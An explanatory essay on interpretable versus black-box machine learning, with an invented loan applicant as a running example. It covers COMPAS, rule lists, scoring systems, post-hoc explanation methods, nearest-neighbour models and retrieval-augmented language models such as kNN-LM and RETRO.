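# Interpretable versus black-box machine learning: accuracy, control and power

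## What counts as an interpretable model and what counts as a black box

Machine learning lets a computer make predictions without anyone writing the rules by hand. Someone collects examples with known answers, say past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and runs a procedure that fits a formula to them. The formula is the *model*, the examples are its *training data*, and the fitting is *training*. Some models are short enough to read in a minute, and these are usually called *interpretable models*. Others, usually called *black boxes*, consist of billions of numbers, and even the people who built them cannot explain in any detail why a given input produces a given output. Researchers have long disagreed about which kind to build and use, partly because each name covers several different things.

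### Weights, networks and test error

Most models contain *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A linear model multiplies each input, such as income or debt, by its own weight and adds up the products. A *neural network* combines many such sums in layers. Each of its units, or *neurons*, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, changes the result in some simple way (often by turning negative values into zero) and passes it to the next layer. A *language model* like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large neural network trained mostly to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in huge amounts of text.

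Training a neural network starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make its predictions on the training data slightly better. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik points out that developers choose the architecture, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the final values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. OpenAI, which makes such networks, similarly acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that training leaves "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". The research paper behind that post, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), says of neural networks, including language models, that "we still understand very little about how they work".

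To check a model, its makers hold some examples back from training and measure the share of them the model gets wrong, called the *test error*. This takes only the model's predictions and the right answers, so it works equally well whether or not anyone can understand the model. A bank can know that its model gets one loan in ten wrong without knowing how the model reaches its answers.

### One loan, decided three ways

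Ana is an invented applicant at an invented bank. She missed a credit-card payment last spring, and her debts equal 60% of her annual income. She has held the same job for five years and has a ten-year credit history, but almost no savings.

The bank might use a points table with five lines:

| Fact about the applicant | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months | 3 |
| Debts above half of a year's income | 2 |
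| Less than two years in the current job | 1 |
| Credit history shorter than three years | 1 |
| Savings above three months' income | −2 |

It refuses anyone with 4 points or more. Ana gets 3 for the missed payment and 2 for her debts, which makes 5, and the bank turns her down. (A loan officer could have made this table up, but a computer can also fit the points to past loans, in which case it is a machine-learning model like any other.)

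Or the bank might use a *nearest-neighbour model*, which keeps the records of all past borrowers, finds the three most similar to Ana and predicts the outcome most of them had. Two of her three defaulted and one repaid, so the answer is again no. This model needs almost no training, but the engineers have to decide what "similar" means, for instance how many euros of debt count for as much as a year in the job.

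The bank might instead use a neural network. Forty numbers from Ana's file go into a layer of 1,000 neurons, which feeds a second layer of 1,000. Every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights between these two layers alone. The network outputs a 31% chance of default, which is above the bank's 20% limit, so the bank denies Ana the loan.

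### Too complicated, or just secret

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes that interpretability cannot have an all-purpose definition because what helps a reader differs from field to field. She writes that the makers of an interpretable model usually constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject (risk should never fall as missed payments rise, for example). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues, also describes constraints that vary by field, and adds that they may make the model, its predictions or the data easier to understand. For *tabular data*, meaning data in rows and columns such as loan or patient records, the constraints usually include limiting the model to a few terms.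 For photographs they usually do not, since few people would find an image classifier understandable just because it looked at only a handful of pixels. These definitions share the idea that an interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it reaches a prediction.

Rudin and colleagues would class the points table as fully interpretable, since a person can understand the whole calculation. The nearest-neighbour model is harder to classify. Nobody could take in the whole model, because it consists of every past borrower's record, but a person can follow each prediction. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues also accept such models as interpretable, though they prefer fully interpretable ones for most tabular problems.

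Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The million-weight network is a black box because it is too complicated, and the bank's five-line table would become one if the bank kept it secret. Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. The company keeps the formula secret, but Rudin thinks, based on the tool's documentation, that it would count as interpretable if the company released it.

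Publishing a model removes secrecy but not complexity. Publishing the secret table would make it an interpretable model. Publishing the network would help much less, because anyone could download its million weights and still not understand its output for Ana. Outsiders with the weights would at least know which inputs the network uses and could run experiments on it, whereas with a secret model, as Rudin notes, they may not even be able to run test cases.

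This distinction matters in European law. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit rating from the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. According to CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the firm may keep its algorithm secret, but business secrecy does not stop information from going to an authority or a court, which must then weigh the interests on both sides. So a company may keep its formula secret, but not the reasons for its decision. A bank that uses a points table could comply easily, but one that uses a neural network would first have to find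 out what the reasons were.

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, one more than Rudin. Firms and states hide some systems on purpose. Other systems are opaque to most people because most people cannot read code. Some remain opaque even to experts with full access, because the mathematics combines a great many variables at once in a way that does not match how humans reason. Rudin's definition does not include the inability to read code, which is a fact about the reader. If the bank published its points table as two pages of program code, an engineer could still make out the table's five lines, but the code would be a black box to Ana.

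### Tracing a prediction to structure or to data

With the points table, Ana can trace her refusal to the model's structure, where two lines gave her 5 points. But she can't tell from the table which past borrowers are the reason a missed payment is worth 3 points rather than 2. With the nearest-neighbour model, she can trace the refusal to three people in the training data, but there is no line for debt or missed payments that would show her the effect of either.

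With the network, researchers have to recover both traces by measurement. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort the methods by what they credit with an output: the features of the input, the training examples, or the components inside the model. *Data attribution* measures how much each training example contributed to a prediction. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. Zhang and colleagues find that the methods share many techniques, such as changing or removing something and seeing how the output changes, although separate communities developed them.

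An easier option is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces after training. One popular method feeds the network many slightly altered copies of Ana's file, fits a small linear model to the resulting predictions, and presents that model's weights as the reasons. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the black box computes. An unfaithful explanation can still reproduce the black box's predictions very well. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she works with, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions while attributing them to a variable the original model didn't use.

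Similar cases can also serve as a post-hoc explanation, which can cause confusion. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a method that explains a trained network's prediction by listing the examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the new case, such as tumours that resemble the new one. If the bank did this for Ana, she would get three past borrowers, just as she would from the nearest-neighbour model. But the network did not compute its 31% from those three people, whereas the nearest-neighbour model computed its refusal only from the three it lists.

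### How much a person can follow, and which person

Lipton's larger complaint was that researchers treated interpretability as something a type of model either has or lacks. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

*Simulatability* means that a person could take the inputs and the weights and work through every step in reasonable time. This takes seconds for the points table but about twelve days for the network, at one multiplication a second without sleep. Size matters more than the type of model. A linear model with 500 inputs has 500 weights, far more than anyone can keep in mind, while a toy network with five inputs and three neurons has only 18 (15 into the neurons, 3 out of them). Lipton concludes that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) are not interpretable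 by nature. If they are big enough, a compact network may be easier to follow. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) contains the same warning about rules. Each one may be simple, but with enough of them nobody can work out the result by thought alone.

A model is *decomposable* if each of its parts means something by itself. A rule that adds 3 points for a missed payment is such a part. An input called "Factor 17", which an analyst has computed from twenty other columns, is not, even in a linear model, and Lipton observes that linear models often need such manufactured inputs to perform as well as networks. Even when a part has a plain meaning, that meaning can depend on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and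 weak immunity.

*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Later authors use the term more loosely, for the procedure that leads from input to output. In that sense, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* counts nearest-neighbour models as transparent, because the procedure is just to find the most similar past case and copy its outcome. Ten years after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under his three headings and still describes interpretability as "an ill-defined concept".

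Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time, when that person lacks knowledge relevant to their purposes. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a list of roles around a machine-learning system, with a loan application as one of its scenarios. Three of these roles are enough to show how much the bank's models differ.

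Ana wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do about it. She can see from the points table every change that would by itself get her the loan: bringing her debts below half her income (3 points), building up savings (also 3), or waiting until the missed payment is a year old (2). The lender may worry that she will borrow her brother's savings for a week, and Tomsett and colleagues note that lenders and applicants want different things in this situation. She learns from the nearest-neighbour model that two people like her defaulted. She might object that they were not much like her, but the bank may be unable to show her their files because these hold personal data. She gets 31% from the network, plus whatever post-hoc explanation the bank supplies, such as "with 2,000 euros less debt you would have qualified". Rudin objects that there are usually several such explanations,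 and the bank does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

An auditor checking for discrimination can see that the table has no line for sex or nationality, and then needs data only to check whether one of the five lines acts as a stand-in for them. With the nearest-neighbour model, the auditor would examine the stored records and the definition of "similar". Reading the network's weights is hopeless, so the auditor would feed in pairs of applicants who differ in one respect and compare the answers. For this test, the bank must have kept the version of the network that made the original decision. It must also keep the original version of the nearest-neighbour model, since adding or deleting any record can change an answer.

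The engineer wants to be able to correct errors. Suppose that one of Ana's two defaulters had in fact repaid and a clerk typed the wrong code. Once the engineer corrects that record, the nearest-neighbour model approves Ana immediately, two to one. The network still gives 31% until the bank retrains it, and the engineer cannot tell in advance whether retraining will change Ana's result. Tomsett and colleagues similarly note that when a company deletes people's data at their request, a nearest-neighbour model changes at once but a network changes only after retraining. Correcting the record does not change the points table either, but the engineer can edit the table by hand. If the engineer reduces the deduction for a missed payment from 3 points to 1, the only additional applicants the bank accepts are those who had missed a payment and scored 4 or 5, including Ana.

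People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what to build. Some think weighty decisions call for models simple enough to read, so Ana should get the points table. Others care less about readable structure than about tracing each prediction to the data behind it and the people who supplied that data. A third group would judge a model only by its performance and use the network if it makes fewer mistakes. A fourth would keep the network but have researchers study its internals to find out how it works. These groups disagree about how much accuracy a readable model gives up, which Rudin thinks is often none. They also disagree about whether people who understand a model can control it better, and about who gains power when a bank or an AI company runs a system that outsiders cannot inspect. Finally, they disagree about the comparison with human brains. Lipton remarks that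 humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, and people routinely let other humans decide about loans.

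## The case for models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin proposes that, for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule, under which anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Even someone who cares only about accuracy could accept this rule, since it never requires giving up accuracy. The disagreement is about how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and who has to look for it. Rudin thinks one usually exists for tabular data, because noisy data tend to fit many different models about equally well. She writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she has worked on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She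 would require the seller of a black box to search for an interpretable model. The search can take a lot of computing and expertise, but she argues that a flawed model costs more.

In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she accepts black boxes where mistakes hardly matter, as in advertising, and where a person can correct the output, as when someone fixes the outlines that software has drawn around organs in a scan. She also says that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. So her case applies much better to parole scores and loan decisions than to chatbots.

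### A parole score and a three-rule rival

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret rearrest score. In 2016 the New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) describes how he went through his assessment and found a mistake. According to *Code of Silence*, a longer account of the case, an official had ticked "yes" on one question instead of "no". Because the company kept the weights secret, Rodríguez couldn't calculate how much the mistake had added to his score, and he couldn't get anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same faulty score and persuaded it to grant him parole anyway. If the board had used a points table like the bank's, he could have changed one line and added up the points again.

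Long questionnaires make data-entry mistakes likely. COMPAS takes 137 inputs, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries. Short, public models still go wrong sometimes. The same paper describes a case in California in which someone entered far too short a criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant went free before his trial and murdered a bystander.

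Against COMPAS, Rudin sets this model:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict rearrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues tested lists like this one on records from Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. They divided the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after fitting it to the other nine. On average, the lists were correct for 66.5% of defendants and COMPAS for 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to the next, so the two were effectively tied. Eight other standard methods, including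 random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), did not differ significantly in accuracy from either.

The test slightly favours the lists. They had learned from other defendants in the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS without using a standard machine-learning method. Angelino and colleagues also followed ProPublica in turning COMPAS's ten-point score into a yes or no, with 5 and above counting as yes, which throws away the difference between a 5 and a 10. Still, it is hard to see what the 137 questions were for if age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest equally well. (Neither method predicts it *well*. Both are wrong about a third of the time.)

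The readable list is not necessarily fair. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted rearrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. But anyone can see a possible source of this difference in the list, which uses age and prior offences. The black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had 4.4 previous crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for the white defendants. People debating whether a court should use a model with this effect can examine the whole model.

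### How a computer finds a rule list

The list looks like one a police officer might have written, but a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS) chose it from an enormous number of candidates. In one set-up, Angelino and colleagues gave the program 122 possible conditions, such as "more than three priors". There are about 1.8 million ways to choose and order three of these, and about 25 billion ways to choose and order five.

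CORELS gives every list a penalty and looks for the list with the smallest:

> penalty = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the minimum reduction in error that justifies adding a rule. It was 0.005 for the Broward lists, so each extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. Older programs usually build a list or tree greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at the moment and never revising the earlier ones. Rudin says the result may have 200 conditions where 5 would have been just as accurate.

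CORELS avoids checking every list by discarding whole families at once, a technique called *branch and bound*. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has a penalty of 0.36. If the first two rules of a list alone misclassify 35% of all cases, any list that starts with them has a penalty of at least 0.35 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.37. Adding more rules can't correct those errors, because later rules apply only to cases that the first two don't cover. So the program can discard every list that begins with this pair without checking each one. It can also discard any rule that applies to less than a share λ of the cases, because such a rule would reduce the error by less than λ but add λ to the penalty.

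Once CORELS has checked or discarded every list, the best one it found is provably optimal. Rudin says this took less than a minute for the Broward data. The proof covers only the training data and lists made from the conditions supplied, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will do best on new defendants or that no other type of model would beat it. The proof is useful mainly for diagnosing why a list performs badly. A bad list from a greedy program could mean that short lists are too crude for the problem or that the program missed a good one, and CORELS lets the analyst rule out the second explanation.

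### Fitting a points table

People have made points tables, or *scoring systems*, by hand since at least the 1920s, and doctors use hundreds of them. Rudin says the obvious way to make one from data, fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights to whole numbers, tends to give inaccurate tables. For example, if three risk factors each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, so a person with all of them gets 0 points instead of 1.2.

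An algorithm called RiskSLIM instead searches directly among tables whose points are whole numbers from −10 to 10. Like CORELS, it minimises error plus a penalty for size, here λ for each line in the table. But it measures error by the *logistic loss*, which penalises a confident wrong prediction more than a hesitant one, because the table has to produce a probability, not just a yes or no.

One of the resulting tables, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk of a seizure in critically ill patients from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Rudin shows it in her lecture slides:

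| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A pattern with a frequency of 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (bursts typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns (LPD, LRDA or BIPD) | 1 |
| Patterns with fast or sharp activity on top | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A hypothetical patient has had a seizure before (1 point), and the EEG shows epileptiform discharges (1) and brief rhythmic discharges (2) but none of the other findings, for a total of 4. The slides list a risk for each total, and these risks follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)), which here gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%. If the doctor isn't sure about the brief rhythmic discharges, she can subtract their 2 points and see that the risk falls to 26.9%, so she knows to check that part of the recording again.

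Rudin reports that the table is as accurate as black-box models and that her collaborators validated it on 2,111 patients from several hospitals. She also reports that using it reduced EEG monitoring time per patient by 63.6%, which let hospitals monitor 2.82 times as many patients. These figures come from the table's developers, but doctors can check for themselves how it reaches a result.

Judges can also adjust the result of a points table for things the table leaves out, which is harder with a secret score. COMPAS ignores the current charge, and Rudin and colleagues found a man in the Florida data who was charged with kidnapping and got the lowest possible risk score because he had no prior offences. Judges are supposed to consider the current charge separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. With a points table, they would see that there was no line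 for the current charge.

### Additive models

A points table is crude about quantities. At Ana's bank, debts of 51% of income cost 2 points, debts of 49% cost nothing, and debts of 300% still cost only 2. An *additive model* replaces each line of the table with a curve:

> score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + a few pairwise terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here β₀ is a starting score that is the same for everyone. Each x is one input, such as debt or age, and each f is a curve that gives the points for every value of that input. A person's score is β₀ plus the points from each curve, and a formula like the one for seizures turns that score into a probability. The points table is the special case in which every curve is a single step.

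A pairwise term covers two inputs that matter more in combination. For example, if a missed payment is a worse sign in someone with large debts, f₁₂ would add extra points when both are present. The model has only a few of these terms, and a person can view each one as a coloured grid because it depends on only two inputs. One common way to train such a model is to start with flat curves and cycle through the inputs repeatedly, bending one curve slightly each time to reduce the remaining error.

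COMPAS itself may be an additive model. Its documentation contains an equation in which the score falls by the same amount for each year of age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores of thousands of people in Broward County against their ages and looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people without a criminal history. If the equation were right, these would have formed a straight line, but they formed a bent one. The researchers estimate that the score falls by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

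Nobody outside the company can check this estimate. Critics replied that the published equation was only an informal description. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* answered that it looked like an exact formula, and that judges or reporters might well read it as one. The company could have prevented this dispute by publishing the model.

Additive models can do well in credit scoring too. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the black boxes were no more accurate on the competition's data.

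### Manholes in Manhattan

Rudin started out using black boxes. *A process for predicting manhole events in Manhattan* describes a system she worked on with Con Edison, New York's electricity company, to rank manholes by their risk of fires, explosions and smoke. The company used the rankings to help decide what to repair first. The data included barely readable notes from repair crews, many tables with no documentation, and some records from as far back as the 1880s. At least 5% of Manhattan's low-voltage cables dated from before 1930, according to Rudin (2012).

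She told Quanta Magazine (2023) that she had liked the idea of an algorithm that would handle the data by itself, but that this made it very hard to work out what was going on. She told AIhub that the black box recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers, who could point out what was wrong with the models and the data. She says accuracy then rose far above anything the black boxes had reached.

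Rudin's paper attributes the big gains to correcting the data and constructing better inputs, which people could do because they understood the models. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Perhaps a black box trained on the corrected data would have done just as well, but her team might never have found the errors with one. Most published comparisons can't show this advantage because they give every method the same finished dataset.

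### Explaining the black box afterwards

A bank might keep its neural network and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin's main objection is that if the explanation always agreed with the network, the bank could use the explanation to make its decisions instead, and if it doesn't always agree, it is sometimes wrong. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is wrong. The bank also now has two models to troubleshoot.

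This argument works better against explanations that claim to describe the whole network than against smaller claims. "With 2,000 euros less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of Ana, and the bank can check it by running the network once more, even though nobody could use that sentence to decide other people's loans. But small claims may leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of a *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of a photograph that most affect a network's output. In one case, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for a single photograph of a dog. They showed which parts of the photograph mattered, but not why the network would label it a dog rather than a flute.

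The two best-known methods for tabular data are LIME and SHAP. LIME is the method from the previous section that fits a small linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of Ana's file, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Someone has to decide what counts as close, and a different choice can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the network's average prediction for all applicants is a 12% risk of default, and only two facts about Ana matter. Knowing only about her missed payment raises the expected prediction to 20%, knowing only about her debts raises it to 17%, and knowing both raises it to 31%. The missed payment therefore adds 8 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, an average of 11. The debts add 5 or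 11, an average of 8. SHAP assigns these averages to the two facts, and together with the starting 12 they add up to 31. With forty inputs there are too many orders to try them all, so software usually estimates the averages.

Ana can't tell from the 8 points for debt whether paying off some of it would help. The points compare the prediction with an average over other applicants, and debt could get the same 8 points whether a slightly smaller debt would lower her predicted risk or raise it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind for methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the prediction and combine in a simple way when models are added together. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is with neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as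 whether a small increase in one input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

Earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had shown that some saliency maps depend little on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys everything a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. Maps from some methods did change, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. These maps looked like simple outlines of the objects in the picture, which made sense to people and so convinced them.

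### When an approximation is good enough

Newton's laws of motion are slightly wrong, but engineers still design cars with them, so being sometimes wrong doesn't by itself make an explanation useless. This is a good reply to the short argument about agreement, and Rudin partly accepts it. She objects to the word "explanation" and would prefer "summary of predictions" or "trend".

But engineers know when Newton's laws fail and roughly how large the error is. The bank can learn some of this about its network by running the network and the explanation on the same thousand applicants and counting how often they agree. That would show whether the explanation predicts the network's outputs, but not whether the two use the same inputs.

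ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS ran into this problem. Its reporters fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had a large weight even with age and criminal history included, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis and got a similar weight. They then subtracted their bent age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the best method's typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account, and that race probably had a large weight in ProPublica's model because the model treated the effect of age as a straight line. But their own curve is also an approximation of a secret model, and they say they can't verify it, so a defendant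 could not have known which analysis to believe.

Approximations are easier to justify when someone uses them to look for faults and then checks each one directly. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which reflects the type of machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. An engineer who sees a heat map highlight the word can cover it, run the network again and see whether the prediction changes, so an occasional wrong map does little harm. Ana can't run the bank's network again, and a wrong explanation might lead her to spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

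## The case for predictions that can be traced to training data

Rudin would give Ana a model she can read, but Michael Capps, of the software company Howso, would rather show her the past cases behind her refusal. In a written statement to the US Senate in 2023, he argued that AI systems should attribute their outputs to source data when they help decide on parole, medical treatment, college admissions or credit. He accepted black boxes for customer-service chatbots, so he draws the line in roughly the same place as Rudin.

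Capps gives the example of a woman who applies for a home loan. The system keeps all past records in their original form and looks up the ten most like hers. If the bank approved all ten, he says the answer is clear. If it approved six and refused four, the system can flag the decision as uncertain and show the records it found.

The records in this example are past decisions, so the system would repeat what the bank's loan officers used to do, including their mistakes. A bank could look up repayments instead, as Ana's does, but even ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one in five people like the applicant default, there is still about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten repay. The loan officer can at least see that the prediction depends on ten people.

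### A nearest-neighbour prediction in numbers

Capps calls this approach *instance-based learning*, a name for nearest-neighbour models and their relatives. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that Ana's bank compares only debts and years in the current job, and that it treats 10 percentage points of debt as equal to one year:

> distance = (difference in debt ÷ 10) + difference in years

Ana has debts of 60% of her income and five years in her job. These are the four past borrowers closest to her:

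| Borrower | Debts (% of income) | Years in job | Distance | Weight (1 ÷ distance) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 70 | 5 | 1 | 1 | defaulted |
| Carla | 60 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | repaid |
| Dev | 80 | 7 | 4 | 0.25 | defaulted |
| Elif | 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.2 | repaid |

This version of the model also uses the three nearest neighbours, but it gives closer ones more weight. Boris and Dev account for 1.25 of the total weight of 1.75, so the model estimates Ana's risk at 71% and the bank refuses her.

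If the bank deleted Boris's record, Elif would move into the top three, the defaulters' share would fall to 0.25 out of 0.95, or 26%, and Ana would get the loan. Deleting Dev's record instead would give 59%, and deleting Carla's would give 86%. Deleting any of the bank's thousands of other customer records would change nothing. These figures are exact, and the bank can work them out in seconds without retraining. No method for tracing a neural network's predictions to its training data is nearly as exact and fast.

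But Ana might ask why 10 points of debt should equal a year in the job. If the bank had treated 4 points as equal to a year, Boris would be 2.5 away, Carla 2, Dev 7 and Elif 6.5. Elif would replace Dev, the estimated risk would be 38%, and Ana would get her loan from the same records. Boris's file shows only what happened to someone the bank considers similar to Ana, so the bank still has to justify how it measures similarity.

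Howso sets the exchange rate from the data. In *Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning*, Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues (2023) hold out each record, predict its entries from the remaining data, and calculate the average error for each column. They then divide differences in a column by that column's error. If the average error were 16 points for debt and 4 years for time in the job, 4 points of debt would count as much as a year, and Ana would be approved. This rule reduces the influence of noisy columns, and the bank could explain it in a sentence or two. But it is a rule of thumb, since a column can be easy to predict and have nothing to do with repaying loans. When there is a single outcome to predict, Banerjee and colleagues suggest also weighting columns by how much they help to predict it.

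Irrelevant columns are an old problem for nearest-neighbour models. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem alongside the choice of distance, the choice of how many neighbours to use, and the *curse of dimensionality*, in which having many columns leaves most records about equally far from the new case, so it matters little which are nearest.

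Howso says it has overcome these problems. Capps told the Senate that instance-based learning now matches the quality of more complex methods. Hazard and nine colleagues, all of whom work for Howso, claim results "at or near state-of-the-art" on most common machine-learning tasks. The 2023 paper, six of whose seven authors also work for Howso, claims state-of-the-art results for sorting cases into classes and spotting anomalies, but only "competitive" ones for predicting quantities. Independent tests of the company's claims are hard to find, but outsiders could run them because Howso publishes its engine's code.

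### Language models that look things up

Researchers have also tried to build lookups into language models. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, started with an ordinary trained network and ran its training text through it once more. At every word they stored 1,024 numbers that the network computes from the preceding text, together with the word that came next. Their system, kNN-LM, computes the same kind of numbers for a new text and finds the closest stored entries. Each entry votes for its own next word, with a weight that shrinks as the distance grows, and the system blends the votes with the network's ordinary prediction:

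> p(word) = λ × p_lookup(word) + (1 − λ) × p_network(word)

On Wikipedia text, the blend worked best with a weight of λ = 0.25 on the lookup and 0.75 on the network. One test passage describes a New Zealand rugby team that had a significant impact on the "development" of the sport. The network alone gave "development" a probability of 12.4%. The lookup gave it 99.8%, nearly all of it because of one stored sentence about the same team's captain. The blended probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 34%. A reader can trace most of that 34% to a single sentence, but over all possible next words, three quarters of the probability still comes from the network.

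The lookup improved predictions, lowering *perplexity* from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In another test, a network trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and given a lookup over 3 billion reached 13.73, while a network trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17.

The stored examples may explain only part of the improvement. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that 55% of it can be achieved without looking anything up, by combining two of the network's internal representations of the text. In the same experiments, an approximate search for neighbours gave better predictions than an exact one.

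The question about similarity is also much harder to answer for kNN-LM than at the bank. When Khandelwal and colleagues combined the network with a simpler model based on short runs of matching words, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. The lookup works because the network itself measures similarity, using 1,024 unnamed numbers. Ana can argue about whether 4 or 10 points of debt equal a year in the job, but kNN-LM has no such figure to argue about.

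*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind model that builds the lookup into the network. RETRO cuts text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, BERT, a separate network whose weights stay fixed, finds similar chunks in a database. RETRO reads these and their continuations while it produces the next chunk. An index of Wikipedia by chunk takes 215 gigabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for kNN-LM, which stores every token. The smaller index allowed the database to grow to 1.75 trillion tokens. With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO beat Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on most tests in a standard text-prediction collection.

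On one Wikipedia test, RETRO's perplexity was 18.97 when it could search only Wikipedia and 3.92 when it could search the full database. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to test passages that were also in the database, where RETRO could copy them. They therefore also tested it on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the data collection ended, and RETRO still beat similar networks that had no database to search, at every size.

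A developer can delete a document from RETRO's database without retraining, as the bank can delete Boris. But RETRO's database overlaps with its training data, so the network may also have learned from the document, and the deletion doesn't undo that. (Supporters of attribution-based control want a stricter separation, so that data owners can decide which predictions their data support.)

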